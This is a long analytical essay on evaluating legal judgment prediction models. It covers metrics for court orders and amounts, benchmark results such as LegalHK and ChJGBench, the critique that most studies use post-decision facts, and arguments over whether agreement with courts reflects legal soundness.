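Counting costs orders also helps a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose a court dismisses 60 of 100 claims with costs to the defendant, and awards the plaintiff a sum, interest and costs in the other 40. A program that ignores the facts and always writes "claim dismissed, plaintiff pays costs" gets 120 of the court's 240 orders right. Its pooled coverage is 50% and its precision is 60%. If costs don't count, its coverage falls to 43%.

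On the other hand, costs matter to the parties, and in a dispute over a small sum they can exceed the sum itself. Courts also sometimes depart from the usual rule, for instance when the winner behaved badly, and predicting that takes legal judgment. A reasonable compromise would be to count costs orders only when they depart from the usual rule, or to report them separately.

Xuan and colleagues make a related distinction by labeling sentences that contain the court's final determination differently from those that add a clarification, a calculation or a consequence. They warn that the boundary can be subtle, because explanations often appear between two orders in the same paragraph.

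Another option is to keep every element but weight some more heavily than others. Chen and colleagues use a model grader to score a civil judgment on five dimensions. The conclusion counts for 35%, amounts for 25%, the allocation of liability for 20%, and the legal basis and the handling of multiple parties or orders for 10% each. Chen and colleagues chose these weights because they consider the outcome, the sums and the liable parties central to a civil judgment.

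In the V-Tex case, suppose the main ruling counted for 60%, the injunction for 30% and costs for 10%. The answer that got only the injunction wrong would then score 70%, and the answer that wrongly set the sale aside would score 40%. This breaks the tie in the table, but someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can decide which system wins. When Chen and colleagues simulated a trial before asking the model Kimi-K2.5 for a judgment, its liability score rose from 5.44 to 5.86 and its conclusion score fell from 5.31 to 5.25. The weighted total rose slightly, from 5.11 to 5.19. If nearly all the weight had been on the conclusion, the version without the simulation would have scored higher.

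Amounts of money need their own scoring rule. Shi and colleagues count a predicted fine as correct if it matches the order of magnitude of the real one. If this means the same number of digits, a prediction of $90,000 is correct when the court imposed $10,000. If it means within a factor of ten, the rule is even looser. The V-Tex dispute was about a gap of roughly this size between the sale price and the experts' valuation. Shi and colleagues state the rule only for fines and don't explain how the grader treated damages and debts.

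Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese judgments, use a stricter measure for fines and payments:

- closeness = 1 − |predicted amount − court's amount| / the larger of the two

For a $10,000 fine, a prediction of $90,000 scores 11% and a prediction of $5,000 scores 50%. This scoring seems clearly better than a pass mark that counts a ninefold error as correct.

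The LegalHK study used GPT-4 as its grader, though GPT-4 had also extracted the list of orders and was one of the models tested. Shi and colleagues report that its assessments "align closely with human evaluation" but give no figure, whereas Hu, Kong and colleagues publish agreement rates for their model grader.

### The results on LegalHK

The language models that Shi and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores below don't show what current models can do. They are still useful for studying the metrics, because every system has all four scores. Contrastive-LJP is the most accurate of the five older BERT-based classifiers, and o1 is an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

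| System | Accuracy | F1 | Element coverage | Element precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive-LJP | 65.34 | 62.53 | 14.37 | 15.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.59 | 21.05 | 32.23 | 28.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, fine-tuned | 72.99 | 69.68 | 55.15 | 55.26 |
| GPT-4 | 73.53 | 70.92 | 61.15 | 62.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.80 | 70.93 | 62.83 | 62.96 |
| o1 | 77.15 | 72.13 | 62.92 | 63.14 |
| LegalReasoner | 80.27 | 76.33 | 64.59 | 65.41 |

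LegalReasoner gave the same answer as the court in four out of five cases, but its output contained less than two thirds of the court's orders. Accuracy alone would overstate how well it predicts what a judgment will require.

The two kinds of score also separate the models differently. GPT-4 was only half a point more accurate than the fine-tuned Qwen model, but its coverage was 6 points higher. The accuracy of o1 was more than 3 points higher than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two models had almost the same coverage. Element coverage therefore seems to add information that accuracy doesn't contain.

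Reporting both element coverage and element precision adds less than one might expect, because the two scores are nearly equal for almost every system. If the grader matched orders one to one and pooled the results, near-equal scores mean that the models wrote about as many orders as the courts did. In seven rows of the full LegalHK table, precision is between 1.10 and 1.12 points above coverage. Such a regular gap is odd for models of such different sizes, and the paper does not explain it.

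The most striking contrast in the table, between the five BERT classifiers' accuracies of about 64% and their coverage of only about 14%, is also the least reliable. Shi and colleagues conclude that such models have a limited ability to capture the details of a judgment. But a classifier picks a label and doesn't write orders, and the paper doesn't explain how these systems received element scores. If the grader had treated the label as a one-element answer, precision would be close to the 64% accuracy, just as the two match for "claim rejected" in the V-Tex case, but the paper reports precision of about 15%. The scoring must have worked in some other way, so the 14% is weak evidence about what the classifiers could do.

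The paper's text and its table also give different figures for LegalReasoner's lead over o1. In the text, the gains are 2.67 points in coverage, 3.27 in precision and 5.20 in F1. Each is one point lower in the table, at 1.67, 2.27 and 4.20. The accuracy gain is 3.12 in both. If the table is right, LegalReasoner's advantage in getting the orders right is rather small, about half its advantage in accuracy.

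To find out which parts of LegalReasoner matter, Shi and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 | Element coverage | Element precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.27 | 76.33 | 64.59 | 65.41 |
| Without dispute points | 75.95 | 73.82 | 61.92 | 63.84 |
| Without verification and correction | 74.49 | 71.36 | 56.47 | 58.39 |
| Without stepwise reasoning | 69.49 | 65.27 | 54.31 | 55.23 |
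| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B only | 72.37 | 68.74 | 54.58 | 55.70 |

The stepwise reasoning mattered most. Without it, the system was less accurate than the plain fine-tuned model. Removing the dispute points or the verifier reduced accuracy by similar amounts, 4.3 and 5.8 points, but coverage fell by 8.1 points without the verifier and only 2.7 without the dispute points. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference, which makes sense if the disputes mainly decide who wins, while checking each step also catches mistakes in the individual orders.

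Shi and colleagues also removed the eight types of correction one at a time, but they published only accuracy for these runs. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points without the correction for misapplied legal principles, but by only 0.4 to 0.6 points without the correction for compensation, joint liability or unenforceable orders. Errors of these last three types may be rare. But they mostly affect how much is due, who has to pay it and whether an order can be carried out, none of which is included in a support-or-reject answer. Element scores for the same runs would have shown whether these corrections helped.

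### The missing baseline

Shi and colleagues don't report how many claims the courts supported, so readers can only estimate from the published scores how accurate a model would be if it gave every claim the same answer. The estimate starts with Llama-3.1-8B, whose F1 is too low to be a macro-F1 and must be for one class, either "support" or "reject".

If TP, FP and FN are written as shares of all cases, then FP + FN is the share of wrong answers, or 1 − accuracy. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and solving this for TP gives:

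- TP = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is 0.2105 × 0.3841 / (2 × 0.7895), or 5.1%. The model's other correct answers, 56.5% of all cases, must belong to the other class. That class makes up at least 56.5% of the test set, so always choosing it would be right at least that often.

The upper limit comes from the system with the most true positives (TP), LegalReasoner without dispute points, which has an accuracy of 75.95% and an F1 of 73.82%. Its TP is 0.7382 × 0.2405 / (2 × 0.2618), or 33.9% of all cases. The F1 class contains at least that share, so the other class contains at most 66.1%. The constant-answer baseline on LegalHK is therefore between about 56% and 66%.

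The BERT classifiers' accuracies, 63.5% to 65.3%, are all within this range. The classifiers, like Llama-3.1-8B, may have been no more accurate than a program that ignores the case. But they did learn something, because their F1 scores were 61.3% to 62.5%. Always choosing the class F1 is calculated for would give a slightly lower score, between 51% and 61% depending on how common that class is.

LegalReasoner is at least 14 points above the baseline and o1 at least 11. These leads are too large to be chance if the systems answered all of the roughly 23,000 test cases. Even so, an accuracy of 80% sounds much less impressive next to a baseline of 66% than next to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

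The same calculation for CMDL gives a baseline between 53% and 67%. The BERT classifiers again scored within that range, at 57% to 59%, and LegalReasoner scored 77%.

These estimates assume that Shi and colleagues calculated F1 for the same class in every row and could read every output as "support" or "reject". If they used macro-F1 in some rows, only the lower limit holds, because it depends on Llama-3.1-8B alone, and the true baseline could be above 66%. If they left unreadable answers out of one score but not the other, neither limit is reliable. The mismatch between the text and the table is another reason not to rely too heavily on the decimals. A count of supported and rejected claims would have made these estimates unnecessary.

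No similar estimate is possible for coverage and precision, because it would require knowing the number and type of orders in each case. This gap is serious because a fixed sentence reached 50% coverage and 60% precision in the hypothetical court above, not far below LegalReasoner's scores.

### Separate scores for newer models

*ChJGBench*, published in November 2026, tests newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, several of which already have successors. Each model had to write the reasoning and orders of a Chinese judgment. Hu, Kong and colleagues score each part separately instead of combining everything into one coverage figure. A civil judgment gets scores for the overall result (upheld, partially upheld or rejected), the sums each party has to pay, the statutes, the disputed issues and the reasoning.

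Gemini 3 Pro had the best results on all three of the more concrete parts of civil judgments, with a macro-F1 of 82.8% on the overall result, an average closeness of 75.8% on payments, and an F1 of 59.5% on the statutes. In administrative cases, where people challenge decisions by public bodies, it scored 85.2% on the overall result but only 44.1% on payments. These two scores use different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how many judgments were wrong. But if every sum were between half and double the right amount, the average closeness on payments would be at least 50%, so many of the model's figures must have been badly off or missing.

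Criminal cases show the same pattern. The best score for the charge was 97.7%, compared with 78.6% for the main punishment and 61.1% for the fine. If a benchmark scored only the charge, the task would look almost solved.

Hu, Kong and colleagues also find that the overall result is a poor way to tell advanced models apart. In civil cases, the top seven of the nine models scored between 74% and 83% on the overall result, but between 22% and 60% on the statutes. Scoring each part separately doesn't always help, since the same seven models were even closer together on civil payments, at 71% to 76%. In administrative cases, however, it changed which model came first. Gemini 3 Pro led Grok-4 by 85.2% to 82.5% on the overall result, but Grok-4 led by 79.6% to 73.2% on the court's non-monetary orders, such as annulling a decision or requiring a new one.

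## The case that most published scores do not measure prediction

Scoring each order separately doesn't change what the model reads. In LegalHK, as in most benchmarks, the facts come from finished judgments, which a lawyer advising a client before the hearing doesn't have. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) argue in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* that most models in this field therefore predict nothing. The models learn to match descriptions of facts with decisions when a court has already written both.

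Medvedeva and McBride give several reasons why the facts in a judgment are not a fair substitute for what the parties knew beforehand. During a lawsuit, each side revises its account to answer the other's, and witnesses may say something at the hearing that they didn't say earlier. If the parties still disagree, the court decides whose account to accept. The judge then writes down only the facts that matter under the legal rules the court considers relevant. Medvedeva and McBride quote Tippett and colleagues, who describe such facts as "tailored for consistency with the decision".

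Facts the court has already settled can raise a score a good deal, even if the judge describes them neutrally. Suppose courts believe the employee in 60% of unfair dismissal cases, and employees win 90% of the time when they are believed and 10% of the time when they are not. A model that reads whom the court believed can be right in 90% of cases. A lawyer who cannot know in advance whom the court will believe does best by always predicting a win, and is right in only 58% of cases (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Deleting phrases that hint at the outcome from the facts section would not close that gap.

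The problem is probably smaller on appeal, where the parties can already read the lower court's findings. But appeal judges still choose which of those findings to repeat.

### Identification, categorisation and forecasting

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) suggests replacing "prediction" with three more exact terms: outcome identification, outcome-based judgment categorisation and outcome forecasting.

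Outcome identification means finding the decision in the full text of a judgment. Legal scholars used to read published Dutch eviction judgments to see how the cases ended. Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021) tried to automate this in *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*. A search for words such as "eviction" and "leave" in the decision part of the text gave the right outcome in 86% of 912 cases, but it failed on sentences saying that eviction was *not* necessary. A classifier given the last 2,500 characters of each judgment was right in 92% of 350 test cases. Always answering "eviction" would have scored 69%.

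The 92% score does not measure prediction, because the input contains the verdict. Identifying outcomes from text that states them is still useful for measuring how often tenants lose their homes, and benchmark builders need it to make their labels. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of UK employment tribunals, gives annotators the full judgment and lets them mark an outcome as impossible to establish.

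In outcome-based categorisation, the model reads part of a finished judgment, usually the facts, with the decision removed, and assigns the case to an outcome. Examples include Aletras and colleagues' study of the European Court of Human Rights, LexGLUE's Task A and the Swiss benchmark. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues see no practical use in working out a decision that anyone can look up. They see value in learning which facts and arguments the model associates with each outcome, since these may show what matters to the court.

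Outcome forecasting uses only material from before the decision. The European Court of Human Rights makes this possible for some cases because it "communicates" them to the government concerned, often years before it rules. It sends the government a document that summarises the facts as the applicant describes them and asks questions about the case, and a model can use this document to forecast the outcome. In a Hungarian case communicated in 2014, the court asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment.

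A chronological split doesn't turn categorisation into forecasting. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues make this point about an earlier study by Medvedeva, which tested on newer cases but still used text produced after the decisions.

Medvedeva and McBride accept that the dispute is partly about vocabulary. In machine learning, "prediction" often just means classification, whereas lawyers use it for something that hasn't happened yet. But they think the difference is more than verbal, because a system that can only identify decisions already made is no use to a client who wants to know how a court will rule.

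### The survey of 171 papers

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 English-language papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12, or 7%, used data suitable for prediction. For three more, the data were private and the descriptions too vague to tell whether they were suitable. Reported scores in the 12 suitable papers ranged from 56% to 79%, while many of the others reported over 90%, including 99% for French courts in one paper and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights in another.

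Seven of the 12 papers used text as input.

| What the model read | What it predicted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of communicated cases | European Court of Human Rights decisions | 75% accuracy |
| Summaries of communicated cases (later, smaller dataset) | European Court of Human Rights decisions | 65–68% accuracy |
| Lower-court decisions | German tax appeals | F1 of 57% |
| Lower-court decisions | Brazilian federal appeals | Matthews correlation of 0.37 |
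| Plaintiffs' claims | US class actions | 67% accuracy |
| Complaints | Rulings on motions in civil cases | 61% accuracy |
| Legal briefs | Judges' decisions | Matthews correlation of 0.48 |

The Matthews correlation is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Most of the remaining papers used coded variables instead of text, including Katz and colleagues' study of the US Supreme Court. The highest score, 79%, was for US asylum decisions, from a model whose inputs included weather and news trends.

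The survey is strong evidence of how researchers test their models, but weaker on how much unsuitable data inflates the scores. The 12 papers cover nine courts and use different metrics, and the score a model would get by always giving the same answer may also differ between them. Harder cases could explain some of the gap in scores. A fairer comparison gives the same model both kinds of text about the same cases. When Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues did this for one test year, a model's macro-F1 was 92% on facts from judgments and 64% on communicated cases.

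The survey also ended before most of the work with large language models, so the 7% may be out of date. Lera and colleagues' 2026 study of US civil cases, for example, does make forecasts. But in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, Medvedeva (2025) complained that few researchers were trying to build forward-looking models. She added that systems which justify their answers with facts from after the decision explain "non-predictions".

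### A valid test set

Medvedeva and McBride's minimum rule is that nothing in the test set may come from the judgments the model has to predict. Researchers should get the input from the parties or from documents available before the decision. The rule covers only testing, so a model may still train on finished judgments, and the extra data might help.

By this rule, CAIL2018, LexGLUE's human rights tasks and ILDC are of "little or no assistance" for forecasting. Medvedeva and McBride know of no research showing that progress on such benchmarks carries over to forecasting. They also worry that when a research community adopts one as its standard, newcomers and policymakers may assume that a high score means good performance on real cases.

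In their view, the safest test is to collect documents from pending cases, record the model's predictions and wait for the court to rule. Because the ruling does not exist yet when the predictions are made, the input cannot include any detail of it, and a large language model cannot have seen it in training.

Testing a model on pending cases is slow. A human rights case can take years, and newer models will probably have replaced the tested one by the time the court rules. Researchers who stop waiting after a year or two will also have results only for the faster cases, which may be easier to predict. Still, they could reuse the collected documents to test later models, at least until the rulings come out.

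### Who would use the forecast

Whether an input is suitable also depends on who will use the system and when. Medvedeva and McBride complain that most papers promise to help "legal professionals" without saying whether they mean judges, clerks, prosecutors or defence lawyers, and that researchers often forget members of the public.

A person thinking of applying to the European Court of Human Rights has their own account of events, their own arguments and perhaps the judgments of domestic courts. These describe the dispute mostly from one side, normally in the language of the applicant's country, so a system for such people would have to handle many languages or serve a single country. The summary of a communicated case would be the wrong test input because it doesn't exist before a person applies, and only about 15–20% of applications ever get one. An applicant who gets one could use it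 then to decide whether to settle.

A large law firm has the written submissions it prepares for hearings, so testing a system for the firm would require submissions the model has never seen and the outcomes of those cases. A judge who has heard both sides and their witnesses knows more than the firm. Medvedeva and McBride don't think judges should use such systems at all, because judges should decide independently and not defer to a machine. They say the test data for a judge's system would have to match what the judge had before issuing the judgment.

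The same model could therefore have three quite different accuracies for the same court, and a figure for one user would be of little use to the others. Even a good forecast would be only part of what a lawyer provides. Medvedeva and McBride note that lawyers rarely tell a client simply "win" or "lose", but warn that the court may not accept the client's version of events or that the law may change.

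Considering what the user can know also reveals less obvious problems with inputs. In a construction dispute, "the value of the claim" is a suitable input if it means the sum the plaintiff asked for, but not if it means the sum established during the proceedings. Another system asks the user a series of questions to predict whether the right to a fair trial was violated. Only a judge can answer some of them authoritatively, so the user has to supply part of the decision the system is meant to predict.

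ADELE, an academic tool for Italian and Bulgarian VAT disputes, lets anyone type in a claim on its website and receive a prediction. According to Medvedeva and McBride, its developers neither trained nor evaluated it on claims written by users, so a taxpayer can't use any score it achieved on judgments to decide how far to trust its prediction.

### Support from other researchers

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, accept the survey's findings and connect them to a wider problem in machine learning called leakage, where the model has access to the answer during the test, which inflates its score. They slightly overstate the evidence when they say that the flawed studies use text that contains the verdict. Medvedeva and McBride found that most of them use the facts section, which may favour one outcome without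 stating it. That kind of leakage is harder to detect, and removing the verdict from the text doesn't eliminate it.

Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether a system has all the information relevant to its task. They contrast court forecasting with a tool that the US Social Security Administration uses to check its benefits decisions. The tool needs only the application and the decision to be able to flag a failure to address one of the applicant's medical claims. Someone forecasting a court case doesn't have all the relevant information, and the result may depend on which judge hears it. Kapoor and colleagues would let a well-tested system point out common errors in a lawyer's brief, but not decide cases or make final recommendations to a judge.

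Feng, Li and Ng make a related criticism of their own field in *Legal Judgment Prediction: A Reflection on the State of the Art* (2026), a position paper for the language-processing conference ACL. They write that most research tries to improve scores on standard datasets and pays little attention to the field's long-term progress, and they ask their colleagues to think beyond such gains. The same three had reviewed the field's milestones in *Legal Judgment Prediction: A Survey of the State of the Art* (2022).

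Their complaint overlaps with Medvedeva and McBride's but is broader, because researchers could chase small gains on a benchmark even if all its inputs came from before the decision. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Feng, Li and Ng helped develop, goes beyond familiar cases by testing how models cope with 31 types of change to a statute. Earlier models were neither built nor tested for such changes. A lawyer would need a model that can handle them whenever the law changes, whatever documents the forecast uses.

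### The reply

Researchers who use finished judgments often have little choice, because many courts publish their decisions but not the parties' submissions. Some courts let people read case files only in person or for a fee. Researchers who used only documents from before the decision would have to leave out most of the world's courts.

*The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a benchmark of UK employment cases, describes its facts and claims as the judges' summaries of what the parties said before or during the hearing. It mentions the debate over prediction and classification, but still calls its task "case outcome prediction". *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) takes the opposite view to Medvedeva and McBride and treats the facts as the only input known before a court processes a case. The events themselves are known by then, but the model's input is the judge's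 account of them, which isn't available until later.

The better reply is that categorisation can test a different ability, which is applying the law to settled facts. Law examiners give students a set of facts and ask who should win, without expecting them to work out what happened. This ability is valuable in a model even if the model can't forecast a trial.

But this defence works only if the facts are enough to determine the outcome. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, tested people on the task and found that they could not answer accurately from descriptions of the facts alone. The experts who did well on ILDC had read everything but the decision. If a model does much better than people from the facts alone, it may be relying on the judge's wording instead of applying the law. A high score can't rule this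 out, so the law-exam argument also needs evidence of how the model reached its answers.

Anyone who replies that a benchmark tests the application of law to settled facts also concedes that its score is not the chance that a forecast will be right. A litigant therefore shouldn't use the score to decide whether to sue or settle. The score also doesn't support using the model to sort new applications, which Aletras and colleagues suggested, because no court has yet established the facts in those cases.

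Liu, Tong and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Legal Fact Prediction*. They point out that the facts a judge will find are hard to obtain early in a case, so they have a model first predict those facts from the evidence and then predict the judgment. Models given only the evidence were much less accurate than models given the judge's facts. Adding the predicted facts recovered 38.5% of the lost accuracy on average.

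## The case that agreement with a court is not legal soundness

A model that read only documents from before each ruling and predicted every decision correctly would pass Medvedeva and McBride's test, but some critics would deny that it had shown any skill in legal reasoning. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, compare such models to a program that forecasts a storm's path from 10,000 earlier storms without understanding the atmosphere. The "behaviorism" in their title refers to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, because this approach treats a judge as a box that turns case documents into decisions, although a judge also owes the losing party an explanation.

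### What makes a decision sound

A decision is legally sound if it rests on established facts, states the law correctly, applies the law validly to the facts and answers the parties' arguments. A decision can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. For example, a judge may cite the right statute but miscount a deadline.

In an invented case, a tenant sues for the return of a $1,200 deposit. The lease ended on 1 March, and on 15 April the landlord sent a list of deductions for a stained carpet. By statute, a landlord who doesn't send the list within 30 days must return the whole deposit, and only a written agreement can extend the deadline. The landlord says the tenant agreed to an extension by phone. The court orders full repayment, and two models predict the same order.

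| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The list came 45 days after the lease ended, as the documents show | The carpet was already stained when the tenant moved in (there is no evidence of this) |
| Law | The 30-day deadline | Landlords may never deduct for carpets (there is no such rule) |
| Application | 45 days is too late, so the landlord must repay everything | The deduction is for a carpet, so the landlord must repay everything |
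| The landlord's argument | A phone call can't extend the deadline | No answer |

Both models score perfectly on case-level accuracy, element coverage and element precision, but only Model A's answer is sound. If the landlord had sent the list on time, Model B's reasoning would still lead to full repayment, while under Model A's the result would depend on whether the tenant had stained the carpet.

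Real models can also be right for poor reasons. In Aletras and colleagues' study of the European Court of Human Rights, the group of words that best predicted outcomes in cases on private and family life included "son", "result" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell warn that a court using this model to sort applications might put cases about sons ahead of cases about daughters. They also suggest that a program with enough data on judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons could reach 79% accuracy by luck. That goes too far, because Aletras and colleagues tested their model on cases it had not seen, where a purely lucky pattern would score about 50%. Irrelevant details that correlate with outcomes are a more serious problem, because they also help predict new cases. If violations were more common in the Russian cases, the word "russian" would improve the predictions, although nationality is not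 a legal ground for finding a violation.

Human judges can fail in the same way. Pasquale and Cashwell quote the legal realist Jerome Frank, who had seen trial judges overeat at lunch and then miss important testimony.

Bench-Capon (2021) points out in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* that courts often split, with majority and minority opinions arguing for different rules. A model that reached the minority's result by equally careful reasoning would get no credit, even though its answer was legally sound.

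### Whether a decision binds because of its reasons

In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt writes that a court closes a dispute but has to justify doing so in light of the arguments it heard. The justification allows people to contest the ruling. In *Data-Driven Prediction of Judgment. Law's New Mode of Existence?* (2020), Hildebrandt argues that using predictive systems to inform the law may change the nature of law, which has so far depended on written text.

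A decision's power to bind the parties doesn't depend on its reasons. A badly reasoned judgment binds them until a higher court overturns it, and a jury's verdict usually comes with no reasons at all. Reasons matter more for precedent. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) explains that in common-law countries such as England and the US, a decision creates a rule for later cases with similar facts. Later judges need the reasons to know which facts matter. An order to repay the deposit is of little use to the next landlord, who needs to know the rule that a phone call can't extend the deadline. A forecast of the outcome alone therefore leaves out the part of the judgment that affects people other than the parties.

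Sceptics reply that nobody can see how judges decide either. A Wisconsin assistant attorney general defended opaque sentencing algorithms by saying that a judge's head is "a black box, too", and legal realists have long dismissed written reasons as cover for other motives. Pasquale and Cashwell answer that judges must still explain important decisions, and that people can question and rebuke a judge who discriminates. This is a good answer because readers can check written reasons, such as a statement that 45 days is more than 30, without knowing the judge's motives.

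Bench-Capon's complaint was about older classifiers. The only explanation that Aletras and colleagues' model offered was a list of heavily weighted words, which for one topic included "court", "January" and "September". Current language models write full legal reasons, so the objection that models have no reasons to offer is out of date. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, grants that AI sounds like a judge when it summarises evidence and states the law, but still considers it structurally incompatible with judicial decision-making. The objection to accuracy scores still applies to language models, because a correct prediction counts the same whether the reasons given for it are good, bad or missing.

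### When the court is wrong

In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) write that "correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision". If a court misapplies the law and the model predicts the resulting decision, the benchmark counts the prediction as a success. Valvoda and colleagues, citing earlier work on the ethics of collecting legal data, raise the concern that datasets may also include rulings that a higher court later reversed.

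Suppose a court decides 100 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and gets the law right in 90. A perfect forecaster would agree with the court in all 100 cases and be legally right in 90. A model that always got the law right would agree with the court in only 90, so a benchmark that measures agreement would rank it lower. A model with 80% agreement could be legally right in as few as 70 cases, if it copied all ten of the court's errors, or as many as 90, if it avoided them all.

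It is hard to say how often courts make such errors. Bench-Capon cites Dutch experiments that suggested an error rate above 20% for welfare decisions, and a 2004 British parliamentary report that gave a rate of 50% for one disability benefit. These figures are old and mostly concern decisions by officials rather than judges. They are still relevant to automation because, as Bench-Capon notes, people tend to see routine, high-volume decisions as the most suitable for AI.

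In harder cases, it's less clear what an error is. Bench-Capon argues that when a judge makes a new rule, there is no independent "fact of the matter" to compare it with. His test is whether the legal profession accepts the rule and whether it survives appeal, which a benchmark cannot measure on the day of the judgment. The same applies to human judges, and legal systems have appeals because judges make mistakes.

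### Bias and changes in the law

Bench-Capon explains that when a court is biased, a prediction model has to reproduce the bias to score well, although everyone agrees that the bias shouldn't exist. Suppose a court wrongly rejects 70 of 100 valid claims from one group. A model that always rejects this group's claims agrees with the court on 70 of them, while a model that applies the law correctly agrees on only 30.

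The bias in the data comes from human judges, so replacing the model with a judge wouldn't remove it. But forecasts could prolong it. Pasquale and Cashwell worry that lawyers will turn away clients with low forecasts, even when their claims have merit. The court would then hear fewer of the arguments that might change its practice.

Courts also change the law deliberately. Hildebrandt warns in *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking* (Radboud University) that relying on systems trained on the past risks "fossilising the law". Valvoda and colleagues cite *Roe v. Wade*, in which the US Supreme Court had to combine constitutional interpretation with moral and political questions about abortion. The court decided *Roe* in 1973 and overruled it in 2022, and agreement with earlier rulings could not have justified either decision.

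This argument applies to only a small part of what courts do. Valvoda and colleagues note that lower-court judges are expected to apply the law set by higher courts, and a judge who departs from it too early risks reversal. Current language models can argue for a new rule when asked, so the problem is again with the score, which gives a model no credit for a better rule until a court adopts it.

### Forecasting and deciding

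Bex and Prakken consider a judge who uses a predictor to learn how colleagues would rule in the same case. The predictor matched 80% of the rulings in its test set. The judge might conclude that there is an 80% chance a colleague would rule as predicted, and that only special circumstances could justify a different ruling.

Bex and Prakken reject this conclusion. The 80% is a frequency in a set of cases, and it applies to a single case only if nothing else about that case is relevant. They compare the situation to drawing a ball from an urn in which 80% of the balls are red and the rest are blue. With no other information, the chance of drawing red is 80%. But someone who knows that the red balls went in first, and that nobody shook the urn, should expect a blue ball on top. A judge who has read the case file has similar extra information about the case.

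On a test set of 60 clear cases and 40 hard ones, a predictor could reach 80% accuracy by being right in all the clear cases and only 20 of the hard ones. Its predictions in hard cases would then be no better than a coin toss. A judge has to study a case to find out whether it is hard, and after doing so has little need for the prediction.

Some models also give a probability for each case. Bex and Prakken reply that a model can give a high probability to a wrong outcome. That reply is weaker if researchers have checked the model's calibration, but even a well-calibrated probability only describes how often an outcome occurs in cases the model treats as similar. The judge may know of a difference between those cases that the model doesn't account for.

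They also reject the comparison with medicine, where doctors might reasonably consult a program that recognises skin cancer better than they do. The doctor and the program have the same task, and a microscope can show which of them was right. A judge has to decide what to do, but a legal predictor estimates what the judge will do. If all judges followed the predictor, its accuracy would rise to 100% even if its answers were legally wrong, and the agreement would show only that the judges had obeyed it.

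This possibility isn't entirely remote. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) describes Aidid and Alarie's *The Legal Singularity* (2023) as the most developed programme for reorganising law around computation and real-time prediction.

Bex and Prakken conclude that judges should not use predictors that can't explain their predictions in legal terms. If a predictor does give legal reasons, the judge should weigh them like an argument from a book or a colleague and ignore the predictor's test score. They accept that scores can justify some general trust in a system. A busy judge could reasonably rely on that trust when choosing a tool to consult, but not when deciding who should win the case.

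### What can be said for agreement

Legal systems also evaluate judges partly by results. A judge's reversal rate is in effect an agreement score with the court above. American appeal courts can even uphold a trial court's result for a reason the trial judge never gave, so a correct result can stand even if the judge's reasoning was bad. By contrast, they generally uphold a government agency's decision only for reasons the agency itself gave. Defenders of agreement scores can fairly ask why a model should have to meet a higher standard than a trial judge.

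When an appeal court reverses a decision, it has read the lower court's reasons and usually explains what was wrong with them. A benchmark only compares the predicted outcome with the court's, so its score is less informative than a reversal, although the benchmark also covers cases that nobody appealed.

Consistency is another argument for agreement, since the law should treat like cases alike. Valvoda and colleagues count consistency among the main potential benefits of language technology. Bex and Prakken respond that a rule requiring all judges to follow one predictor would make them consistent but also make them repeat its mistakes. They add that a text-based model may overlook a small difference in wording that matters greatly in law. Both points are true, but they compare the predictor with an ideal judge. If real judges often disagree, an imperfect predictor might still make outcomes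 more consistent.

The best argument for treating agreement as evidence of legal soundness is that high agreement across many varied cases is hard to achieve without some grasp of the law. A shortcut that works for rental deposits won't help with tax appeals or assault charges. If a model predicts rulings in all these areas, and could not have seen those rulings or learned the outcome from the input, it has probably learned a good deal of law.

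This evidence is stronger the further the model's accuracy is above the constant-answer baseline. But Bench-Capon recalls his 1993 experiments, which showed that a neural network can be highly accurate without having learned a complete set of correct rules. A model that knows the law well can also reason badly in a particular case.

Still, critics shouldn't rely on models being inaccurate. Bench-Capon wrote in 2021 that machine-learning predictors had long been stuck at about 80% accuracy, but newer models have scored higher on several parts of Chinese judgments. The argument about reasons would apply even if models predicted every outcome correctly.

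### Where a forecast is enough

Bex and Prakken limit their conclusions to judges and accept that predictors may have other good uses. An insurer with 1,000 pending claims, for example, needs to know roughly how much money to set aside. The urn problem matters much less here because the insurer cares about the total. If the forecasts are well calibrated, errors in individual cases largely cancel out, and the insurer doesn't need to know why each claim will succeed. The insurer still has to assume that judges will keep deciding on the same grounds and that the mix of cases won't change.

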